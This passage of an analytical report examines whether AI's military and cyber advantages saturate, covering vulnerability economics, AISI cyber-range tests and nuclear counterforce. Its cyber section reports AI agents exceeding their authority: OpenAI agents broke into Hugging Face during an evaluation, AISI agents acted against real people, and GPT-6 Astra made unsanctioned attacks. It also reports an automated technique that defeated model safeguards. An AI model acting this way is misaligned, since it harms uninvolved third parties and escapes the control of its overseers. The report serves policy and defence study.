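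For weapons, the human constraints are probably the easiest to relax. A government at war can waive safety rules, take over factories and accept failures that would end a medical trial, though a treaty may still prevent some tests. The other four limits apply to weapons as much as to biology. Metal, for example, takes as long to cast and cool in wartime as in peacetime.

### Tasks that no intelligence can do much better

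On some tasks, no system can do much better than humans, however intelligent it is. One reason is that humans may already perform perfectly, as any careful adult does at noughts and crosses. Another is that the necessary information may not exist or may be out of reach. For example, if a spy enciphers a message with a random key as long as the message and uses the key only once, even a very intelligent interceptor without the key can learn only the message's length from the text, because the text could equally have come from any message of that length.

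Chaotic systems, such as the weather, impose a less absolute limit. Small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. If an error doubles every *D* days, a forecast stays useful for about

*D × log2(largest tolerable error / starting error)* days.

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by about ten days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by about 20. In real weather, errors at the smallest scales grow even faster, so better measurements help less. Forecasts of the weather on a particular day lose most of their value after ten days to two weeks. A superintelligence with the same instruments could do only slightly better.

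Intelligence also helps with events it cannot predict. A pilot who cannot forecast gusts of wind can still land safely by correcting for each one, and engineers build bridges to withstand storms that nobody can date in advance. Correcting errors requires constant contact with the system, because they start growing again when the corrections stop. Limits on prediction therefore constrain long-range plans more than they constrain a system that can watch and react.

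Human behaviour may be partly chaotic. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but researchers do not know whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances enough to make people's decisions unpredictable. If it does, even a very intelligent system could not predict a rival government's reactions far ahead.

### Mathematics and software

Mathematics comes closest to work that consists only of thinking. A proof needs no laboratory, and if someone writes it in a formal language, a program can check every step. AI has improved quickly at mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems but took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit of two sessions of four and a half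 hours. Researchers have since used AI on open problems.

Mathematics is therefore the best case for the multiplier formula, because extra computing can produce answers without anyone waiting for a machine part or a cell culture. People can still limit the pace, since they choose which questions matter and mathematicians have to read any proof that a program has not checked. A theorem also has no military effect until an engineer finds a use for it and someone builds the result.

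Software needs no physical work, but the gains from AI there have still shrunk before reaching users. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and followed both for 30 weeks. The tools came in three generations, from software that suggests the next line to agents that work on their own.

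| Stage of the work | Output after adopting all three generations, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, based on how the gains shrink at each stage. That estimate puts software in the top row of the earlier table of ceilings. They also found that the number of new apps in four large app stores rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

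Developers who start using AI may be about to work harder anyway, which would inflate the results. To check, the economists ran the same comparison for a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect. For Docker, a tool that packages software, they found a lasting rise of about 23 per cent, far below the effect of AI agents. The gain in releases may be smaller because people are too slow to review the extra code, as the weak-link view predicts, or because much of that code is worth little. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. The data cover only public projects, so they exclude most of the software that companies write for themselves.

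The study shows that a weak link need not be physical. Code can be sent almost instantly, but people still review it, decide when it is ready and choose whether to use it. A purely physical account of AI's limits would miss this. The study also suggests that the limit may be temporary in software, since AI could take over reviewing code as it has taken over much of the writing.

### Novices in a laboratory

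Laboratory work provides a more direct test of whether AI advice improves physical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on a series of standard biology tasks without human guidance. Of these participants, 77 could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

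Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core part of the series, which was the main outcome. The difference was not significant. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

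The trial is better evidence against a dramatic effect than against a moderate one, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It also tested only beginners using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about experts or later models. But the mid-2025 models already scored well on written biology tests, sometimes better than specialists, so the trial is good evidence that high scores on such tests do not automatically carry over to work done by hand.

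### Weapons limited by expertise and by material

The share *s* in the weak-link formula differs between weapons whose main cost is expertise and weapons whose main cost is material. If expertise became free, a project that spent 90 per cent of its budget on it would cost a tenth as much, while one that spent 10 per cent would still cost nine-tenths as much. Biological weapons are probably closer to the first case and nuclear weapons to the second.

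Expertise can be the scarce part, as it was for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had ample money, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed because its members did not understand what they were working with. However, the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that part of expertise is skill that people acquire by practice, and a model that answers every question correctly cannot practise for them. An AI system that supplies knowledge therefore removes less of the obstacle than one would expect from the cost shares, at least until robots can do the handling or models become much better teachers.

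The gain also depends on who receives the help. A large state already employs weapons scientists, so expertise from AI adds little, and its factories, test ranges and materials still limit what it can build. A small group starts with almost no expertise, so it could gain far more in proportion while remaining much weaker than the state. AI could narrow the gap between the two without making the strongest militaries much stronger.

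A weapon can change category. Uranium enrichment became much cheaper in the twentieth century when engineers adopted a process that used a small fraction of the electricity the earlier one needed. If AI found further savings of that kind, it would reduce the material obstacle as well as the need for expertise, though someone would still have to build the new plant.

Weak links also make it easier to destroy something than to produce it. A missile works only if every part does, so someone who wants to stop it needs only one part to fail. Jones argues that weak links may therefore slow the benefits of AI and speed up its risks. His example is an AI system with superhuman skill at software engineering, which a criminal could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The criminal would need to find only one flaw in the target's computers.

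## Does AI favour attack or defence in cyber, and does the advantage level off?

Finding that one flaw takes thought, computing and a network connection, but almost no physical work. Cyber is therefore the hardest test of the claim that physical limits hold weapons back. The rocket equation and the cost of enriched uranium do not limit an attack that consists of computer instructions. The usefulness of such attacks is limited, if at all, by the finite number of flaws in software and defenders' ability to remove them.

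The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that AI is helping attackers more than defenders for now, mainly because organisations take too long to repair flaws. The attackers' advantage could level off and then shrink for software whose owners find and fix almost every flaw before anyone else finds it. Many owners of internet-connected equipment do not maintain it that well, and some cannot.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and the offence-defence balance

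A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer system do what its owner never allowed, such as showing one customer's records to another. Most are ordinary programming mistakes. After someone discovers a flaw, the developer has to write a patch, which is a software change that removes it, and each system stays open to attack until its user installs the patch. Attackers most want zero days, which are flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used four.

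The offence-defence balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing one. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1. A lower ratio means an easier attack.

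Attackers and defenders of computer systems use many of the same tools, because both look for flaws and try to break in, though defenders do so as a test. Some scholars conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a balance in cyber. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that this similarity is easy to overstate. Some work is purely defensive, such as rewriting old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common class of mistakes in how programs handle memory.

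### Why growing effort could help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the balance between attack and defence can change when both sides spend more, even if they spend equally. A wall along half of a country's border achieves little, because the enemy can go round it, but a wall along the whole border might keep the enemy out. Doubling the wall's length therefore more than doubles its value. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its fortifications against Germany, along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. With twice the resources on both sides, the defence would plausibly have done better.

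The search for software flaws works in a similar way. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds stays unpatched. As both search harder, the attacker's stock grows at first. But the number of flaws is finite, and a defender who keeps searching eventually finds nearly all of them. The attacker may find them too, but they are worthless once the defender has patched them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest version, the attacker can expect to hold

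*A × (N − D) / N*

zero days, where *N* is the number of flaws, *A* is the number the attacker finds and *D* is the number the defender finds. With ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten.

This pattern holds only when the defender can cover every point of attack and covering a point makes an attack there fail. Missile defence probably does not meet the first condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through on average, so ten missiles score 2.5 hits and a hundred score 25. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors get in each other's way long before there are enough to block every path. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders might eventually fill the airspace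 around a target with drones, because drones could coordinate and hover there, but the two are far from certain.

In this theory, progress in AI counts as an increase in effort. A program that searches for flaws ten times faster has much the same effect as ten times as many people searching. If both sides get the program, its effect depends on whether extra searching still adds to the attacker's stock of flaws or has begun to deplete it.

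### A calculation with 100 flaws

The following illustration uses assumed numbers. A piece of software has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender patches everything it finds. The attacker then holds a particular unpatched flaw with probability *p(1 − p)*, and the chance of holding at least one is

*1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100*

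| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Unpatched flaws the attacker can expect to hold | Chance of holding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

Across most of the table, an attacker who needs only one flaw is almost sure to have one. Between *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the defender's extra work removes nearly two-thirds of the attacker's stock of flaws without making a break-in noticeably less likely. Almost all of the benefit to the defender comes at the end of the table, where only one flaw in a hundred or a thousand escapes.

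The table also explains an old dispute among security researchers over whether defenders gain much by hunting for flaws. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that they gain little, because an attacker is unlikely to find the same ones. He is right at *p* = 0.01, where the defender's search removes only 1 per cent of the flaws the attacker has found, but not at *p* = 0.99, where it removes 99 per cent. So defenders' experience of searching with human experts may be a poor guide to what they could achieve with much better tools.

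### What the calculation leaves out

Attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools will probably find similar flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that discoveries by automated tools may overlap more than those by people working in their own ways. If the overlap removed nine-tenths of the flaws that only the attacker would otherwise have found, the expected number of these flaws at *p* = 0.5 would fall from 25 to 2.5. The attacker would still have a 92 per cent chance of holding at least one, so even a large overlap leaves the defender at risk in the middle of the table.

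Most of the other omissions favour the attacker. Software keeps changing, and new code brings flaws that nobody has searched for yet. If a program at *p* = 0.999 gains ten new flaws that each side has only a 10 per cent chance of finding so far, the attacker's chance of holding at least one unpatched flaw rises from 10 to 65 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found that AI helps developers write far more code, which adds to this problem. Developers can avoid most of the danger by searching new code before they release it, because attackers usually cannot see it until then.

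The calculation also assumes that every patch takes effect at once. If defenders find 99.9 per cent of the flaws but have installed only 99 per cent of the patches when the attack comes, the attacker's chance rises from 10 to 67 per cent. With 90 per cent installed, it is almost 100 per cent. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), software patches are relatively easy to make, usually remove the flaw completely and reach users through automatic updates. This is true of phones and web browsers, but much less true of factories that cannot easily stop their machines to install patches.

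Some devices never receive patches, because the manufacturer has gone out of business or no longer supports them. If such a device has 20 flaws, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of finding each flaw has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance of finding each flaw rises to 10 per cent, the chance of finding at least one rises to 88 per cent. Better AI can therefore only make the device more dangerous to own, until its owner disconnects or replaces it.

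An attacker who has stolen an employee's password can log in as that employee without exploiting a software flaw. If an organisation faces a 20 per cent chance of this each year, even perfect software does not reduce its total annual risk below 20 per cent. Stronger forms of login can reduce this risk, but finding more flaws does not.

One side may also have a better AI model than the other. If the defender finds 99.9 per cent of flaws and the attacker, with an older model, finds half, the attacker has about a 5 per cent chance of knowing of an unpatched flaw. If the attacker has the better model, the chance is almost 100 per cent. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through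 most of 2025. Defenders with early access to a new model therefore have about half a year to search their systems before attackers can freely obtain something similar.

A lead in ability also matters less as performance approaches a ceiling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that no side can then rely on having the better model, so safety depends on whether the ability itself favours attack or defence. It gives the example of biology, where even a very capable AI system might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker system. Defenders are better placed at the ceiling in software, because knowing about a flaw is usually most of the work of fixing it.

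*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines a different problem for smaller organisations, which used to be partly protected by a shortage of skilled attackers. The paper cites a finding by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart that turning a known flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average, and that researchers in the field stayed up to date for only about three years. Suppose those three weeks cost an attacker 10,000 dollars, and a small firm would yield only 3,000. The attack would lose money. If an AI agent can do the same work for 200 dollars, the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's defences are no worse.

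AI systems are themselves becoming targets. A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but nobody can point to the weight in an AI model that makes it obey a malicious instruction. Developers therefore train the model to refuse, which makes failures rarer but doesn't guarantee that none remain. In February 2026 AISI reported an automated technique that defeated the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* tentatively concludes that releasing a model's weights favours attackers, whereas publishing ordinary software often favours defenders. An organisation that gives an AI agent access to its files to defend them also gives attackers a system they can try to manipulate.

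### What AISI has measured

AISI tests frontier models, often before release, and estimates their time horizons on cyber tasks as METR does for software work. In these tasks, models must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. At the 80 per cent success rate AISI uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

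AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described performance in some areas as doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimated doubling time for cyber to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, found that this figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. By then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

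These tests are almost too easy to measure the newest models, as METR's were. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and completed the sixth when AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

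AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through in many steps.

| Range | Kind of network | AI model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | small company, weakly defended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | the same | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
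| Zero Energy | research company, well secured | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | the same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | the same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newest and most surprising results come from Zero Energy, a network that specialists spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI had planted a way in to its earlier ranges, but the specialists did not plant one here. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of 168 dollars. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost 429 dollars. The models formed and tested hypotheses and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier ranges.

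AISI's forecasts proved too low, although it had kept raising them all year, according to Cursdeguvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range "to remain a challenge for much longer", in Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the software lacked the latest patches. The most important difference is probably that no security team was monitoring the network. A team that notices an intruder during a 15-hour attack can disconnect the affected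 machines, and the test does not show whether the models could avoid detection. AISI is planning a version with stronger isolation and separate starting points inside and outside the network.

Other features made the test harder. Larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, thinks many real company networks may be less secure than the test network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

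Zero Energy has a more basic gap as a measure of the offence-defence balance. Human experts secured the network and AI attacked it, so the test covers only the case where the attacker has much better tools than the defender. In that case, the calculation with 100 flaws gives the attacker almost certain success. But the network's owner could also have run GPT-6.2 Astra for 168 dollars and repaired whatever it found. A test of the balance would let the same model search and repair the network first, then let another copy attack it.

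### The Critical threshold and attacks on real systems

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies its models by how dangerous they are. In cyber, a model reaches the High level if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, as a precaution. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model and said it would restrict the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to Cursdeguvernare, AISI's Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

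Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so the scale cannot measure progress beyond it. The level also describes what a model could do with its safeguards off. Any resulting harm depends on who gets the model and the state of the systems they attack.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its model training for two weeks. AISI has reported an incident of its own, in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine test. It also found in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The offence-defence balance is usually defined by comparing what an attacker and a defender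 spend. In these cases nobody had decided to attack the victim, so the victim's defences could not have discouraged anyone.

People have also used AI against governments. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October 2026 and had to shut down several applications, most of which were working again by 19 November. An AI-assisted attack also disrupted Britain's welfare and pensions department, and Canada found a breach in its online system for export permits, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The permit system was back in service within three days. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) also reports warnings from Italy and Switzerland about autonomous AI attacks on critical infrastructure.

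The Canadian government said many of the techniques and flaws were already well known, and that AI helped attackers use them faster, leaving less time to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had reached the same view early in the year, finding that AI had mainly sped up or enlarged existing kinds of attack. It could not determine AI's effect on how often attacks occur, partly because better detection also produces more reports. If many of the flaws were already known, these organisations' main difficulty was applying patches. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of this advice is new.

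### What AI does for defenders

The best public figures on AI-assisted defence concern the Firefox web browser. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the browser. An earlier Claude Opus model had found 22, 14 of them highly severe. Nobody has published the severity of the 271, so they may include many minor ones.

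This twelvefold increase is good news for Firefox's users, who receive automatic updates. It also shows how incomplete the earlier search was. If all 293 flaws were already there when the first model looked, that model found at most 7.5 per cent of them, and an attacker with a comparable tool would probably have found different ones. A defender near the safe end of the table would instead see each better model find fewer flaws than the last.

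Defenders can estimate more directly how many flaws remain by having two teams search the same program separately. Suppose each team finds 200 flaws and 190 of them are the same. If the searches are independent, each team has found about 95 per cent of the flaws, so the total is about 210. An overlap of only 20 would suggest a total of 2,000, about four-fifths of which neither team had found. Teams that use the same AI model will find more of the same flaws than independent teams, which would make the software look safer than it is.

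A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a program has no flaws left, which finding flaws one at a time can never do. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, behaves as its specification requires. seL4 has about 9,000 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for a 50-million-line operating system would take about 110,000 person-years, so engineers have mostly used the method for small components whose failure would be very damaging.

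AI could reduce that cost considerably, because it has improved quickly at work that a program can check. A proof that passes the check is equally good whether a person or a machine wrote it. But the proof covers only what the specification mentions, assumes that the hardware works as described, and doesn't protect against a stolen password. Old software may also have no specification, so people would first have to decide what it was supposed to do.

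### Will attackers stay ahead?

The case for a lasting attacker advantage is that developers keep adding code, owners are slow to install patches, and an attacker can choose the weakest of thousands of organisations. Fakti reports AISI's view that open-weight models with abilities comparable to the Astra models may appear in 2027. Once anyone can download such a model, its developer can no longer withdraw access from people who misuse it. But all these conditions concern how defenders behave and how quickly they act, and an organisation that searches its code for vulnerabilities before release and patches within hours avoids most of them.

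Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory supports the view that the danger is transitional. They argue that if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear, this would "decisively favor defense". The theory does not determine how long that would take. As an illustration, suppose a side's chance of finding any given flaw is *1 − e^(−E)*, where *E* is its search effort, so each extra hour of searching finds fewer new flaws than the last. Raising that chance from 1 to 99 per cent takes about 460 times the effort, or nearly nine doublings. If AI doubled effective effort every 4.7 months, the transition would last about three and a half years, and at eight months per doubling it would last about six. Starting from 50 per cent, the faster pace would need only a little over a year. AISI's doubling times are for task length, not search effort, so the true periods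 could be quite different.

After that point the defender's position improves quickly. Reaching 99.9 per cent takes only 50 per cent more effort than reaching 99 per cent, and it cuts the attacker's chance of holding an unpatched flaw from 63 to 10 per cent.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, thinks timing matters more than which side eventually wins. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he describes a first-mover advantage that is "significant but perishable". A government that uses AI to repair its systems before rivals use AI to attack them is much safer, but only until the next generation of tools. He expects the contest to continue because both sides will keep adapting. He faults the American defence establishment for reacting slowly, partly because some officials expect a future superintelligence to change everything anyway.

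Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, cautioned in 2026 that early claims about Mythos Preview risked overstating the immediate threat, and noted that similar warnings had come with earlier AI tools, according to The Record. The Zero Energy results weaken the suggestion that AI's abilities were exaggerated, but they do not refute his point about immediate harm. The attacks on governments that autumn disrupted particular services for days or weeks, and many of the flaws involved were old.

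Danzig's perishable advantage and Garfinkel and Dafoe's eventual defender advantage can both be right, for different systems. A browser maker with automatic updates and early access to the best AI models could get through the transition in a few years. After that, better AI would add little to what an attacker could do to its users, so AI's usefulness for attack would be bounded even while its performance kept rising. Where owners cannot install patches, better AI keeps helping attackers until someone replaces the equipment, and control systems in power stations and water plants can stay in service for 20 years or more.

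## What does the difference mean for deterrence and arms control?

Nuclear rivals have been able to accept unequal arsenals because extra warheads soon stop being useful, which has helped keep deterrence stable. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI also stops being useful at some point. The most serious worry is that a country far ahead in AI could find and destroy its rivals' nuclear forces, which would undo that stability. That country would first have to build a great deal of hardware, so the danger depends on how long its lead lasts.

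### Why saturation made the nuclear balance steadier

A country has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. When two rivals both have it, neither can start a nuclear war without expecting its own destruction. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. McNamara estimated that a few hundred delivered weapons were enough to assure destruction. A government that is sure it can deliver that many has little to fear if a rival builds a thousand more.

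This reasoning depends on how many warheads survive an attack. The table below shows a hypothetical case in which a country owns 1,000 warheads and its rival strikes first.

| Share destroyed before launch | Warheads left | Warheads that arrive if missile defence stops nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.1 |

An attacker who destroys 90 per cent of a thousand-warhead arsenal still faces a hundred warheads. A disarming strike is therefore worthwhile only if it destroys almost the whole arsenal, which has made such strikes unattractive. Better targeting and better missile defence are more dangerous together than alone, however, because each multiplies the other's effect.

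The nuclear balance has come under strain before. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new Peacekeeper missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. At the time, the United States could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines.

### Does a lead in AI level off?

Suppose a follower reaches each level of AI *L* months after the leader, and effective compute doubles every *T* months. The leader then has 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much effective compute as the follower. Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. The table shows the compute ratio that lead would give at different doubling times.

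| Doubling time (months) | Leader's advantage with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.8-fold |
| 4 | 3.4-fold |
| 2 | 11-fold |
| 1 | 128-fold |

The leader's advantage stays constant if progress is steady, grows if progress accelerates, and shrinks if AI approaches a ceiling. Progress would accelerate in a software loop with returns to research above 1. Whether an AI lead saturates therefore depends largely on whether progress will accelerate, which is unsettled.

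More effective compute does not translate directly into military power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask what it would take to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of other states. They imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

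They also think a long lead would be hard to keep, because followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would withstand the best-resourced governments. Pimpale expects leads to grow instead. He attributes today's small gaps to researchers who take secrets with them when they change employers, which governments could stop, and he expects stronger AI to improve itself faster.

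His own timetable weakens the case for alarm about a short lead. He estimates that after gaining a sufficient lead, a country would need two to five years to field the weapons for a disarming strike. If the lead were seven months, the follower would have AI as good as the leader's original system for at least 17 months of that time, and could use them to protect its forces.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

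According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), a successful first strike requires the attacker to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles the victim still launches, and be willing to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that expense has prevented such a strike, and that AI could remove much of that expense by the mid-2030s, even if it isn't superintelligent.

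Missile submarines survive because nobody knows where they are. An hour after being sighted, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 310 square kilometres. After a day, the area is 181,000 square kilometres, about the size of Syria. A hunter therefore needs frequent sightings, and getting them across whole oceans has been prohibitively expensive.

Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Other satellites would use lasers to search up to 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine continuously. The plan requires manufacturing and launches as well as analysis, and the drones can't yet operate well enough on their own.

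The same radar satellites could look for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. In peacetime most of these trucks stay in known garrisons, so a surprise attacker would not need to search for them. Once a government sends them out, satellites and image-recognition software would have to find them, and the defender could add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, doubts that AI would settle this contest between hiders and finders, because it could help the hider as much as the finder. For example, AI could guide underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine, or insert false images into a satellite feed. If each real submarine had nine convincing imitations, an attacker would have to follow ten times as many objects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung,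 2026) cites a similar argument by the political scientist James Fearon, that countermeasures could defeat even attackers' schemes devised by a superintelligence.

Neither argument rules out a temporary advantage. But the attacker has to find nearly everything, and be confident of having done so, because the defender needs only a few survivors.

### Missile defence

Missile defence has failed mainly because of cost. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and an interceptor costs 10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. Pimpale supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to 100,000 dollars while the rival's missiles cost as much as before, which would make interceptors worth building. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the article's forecast for military hardware is tenfold, which would only make the two prices equal.

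Even a tenfold price reduction would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have 31 to 51 per cent of their present costs, so prices could fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to remove two-thirds to four-fifths of the remaining costs, which include materials, welding and assembly.

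Pimpale answers that much of the price of components pays for thinking. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over 100,000 dollars although its parts cost a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over very few units. This is a good reason to expect large savings, but some of the testing is physical work.

Pimpale's scheme would also be far larger than present systems. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If failures are independent, six interceptors have a 99 per cent chance of stopping one warhead, so 600 would stop all but about one of a hundred. Pimpale's scheme needs thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. The number in space is so large because satellites circle the Earth, and few would be in the right place at any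 moment.

States can also bypass a missile shield. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed torpedo that interceptors in space could not stop. The American "Golden Dome" programme aims to put interceptors in orbit, so rivals may respond to the prospect of a shield long before one works.

### Attacks on command, and haste

Cyberattacks on nuclear command require little physical construction, but Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could simply hack a warning system. The Modern War Institute reports an estimate that American nuclear command consists of more than 250 separate systems with different levels of automation, so a single flaw is unlikely to disable all of it.

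An attacker might instead try to make leaders hesitate. Pimpale estimates that they need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order retaliation, while a submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. False data or a confusing failure could use up the few minutes available. Governments that fear this may put their forces on higher alert, which raises the risk of launching by mistake.

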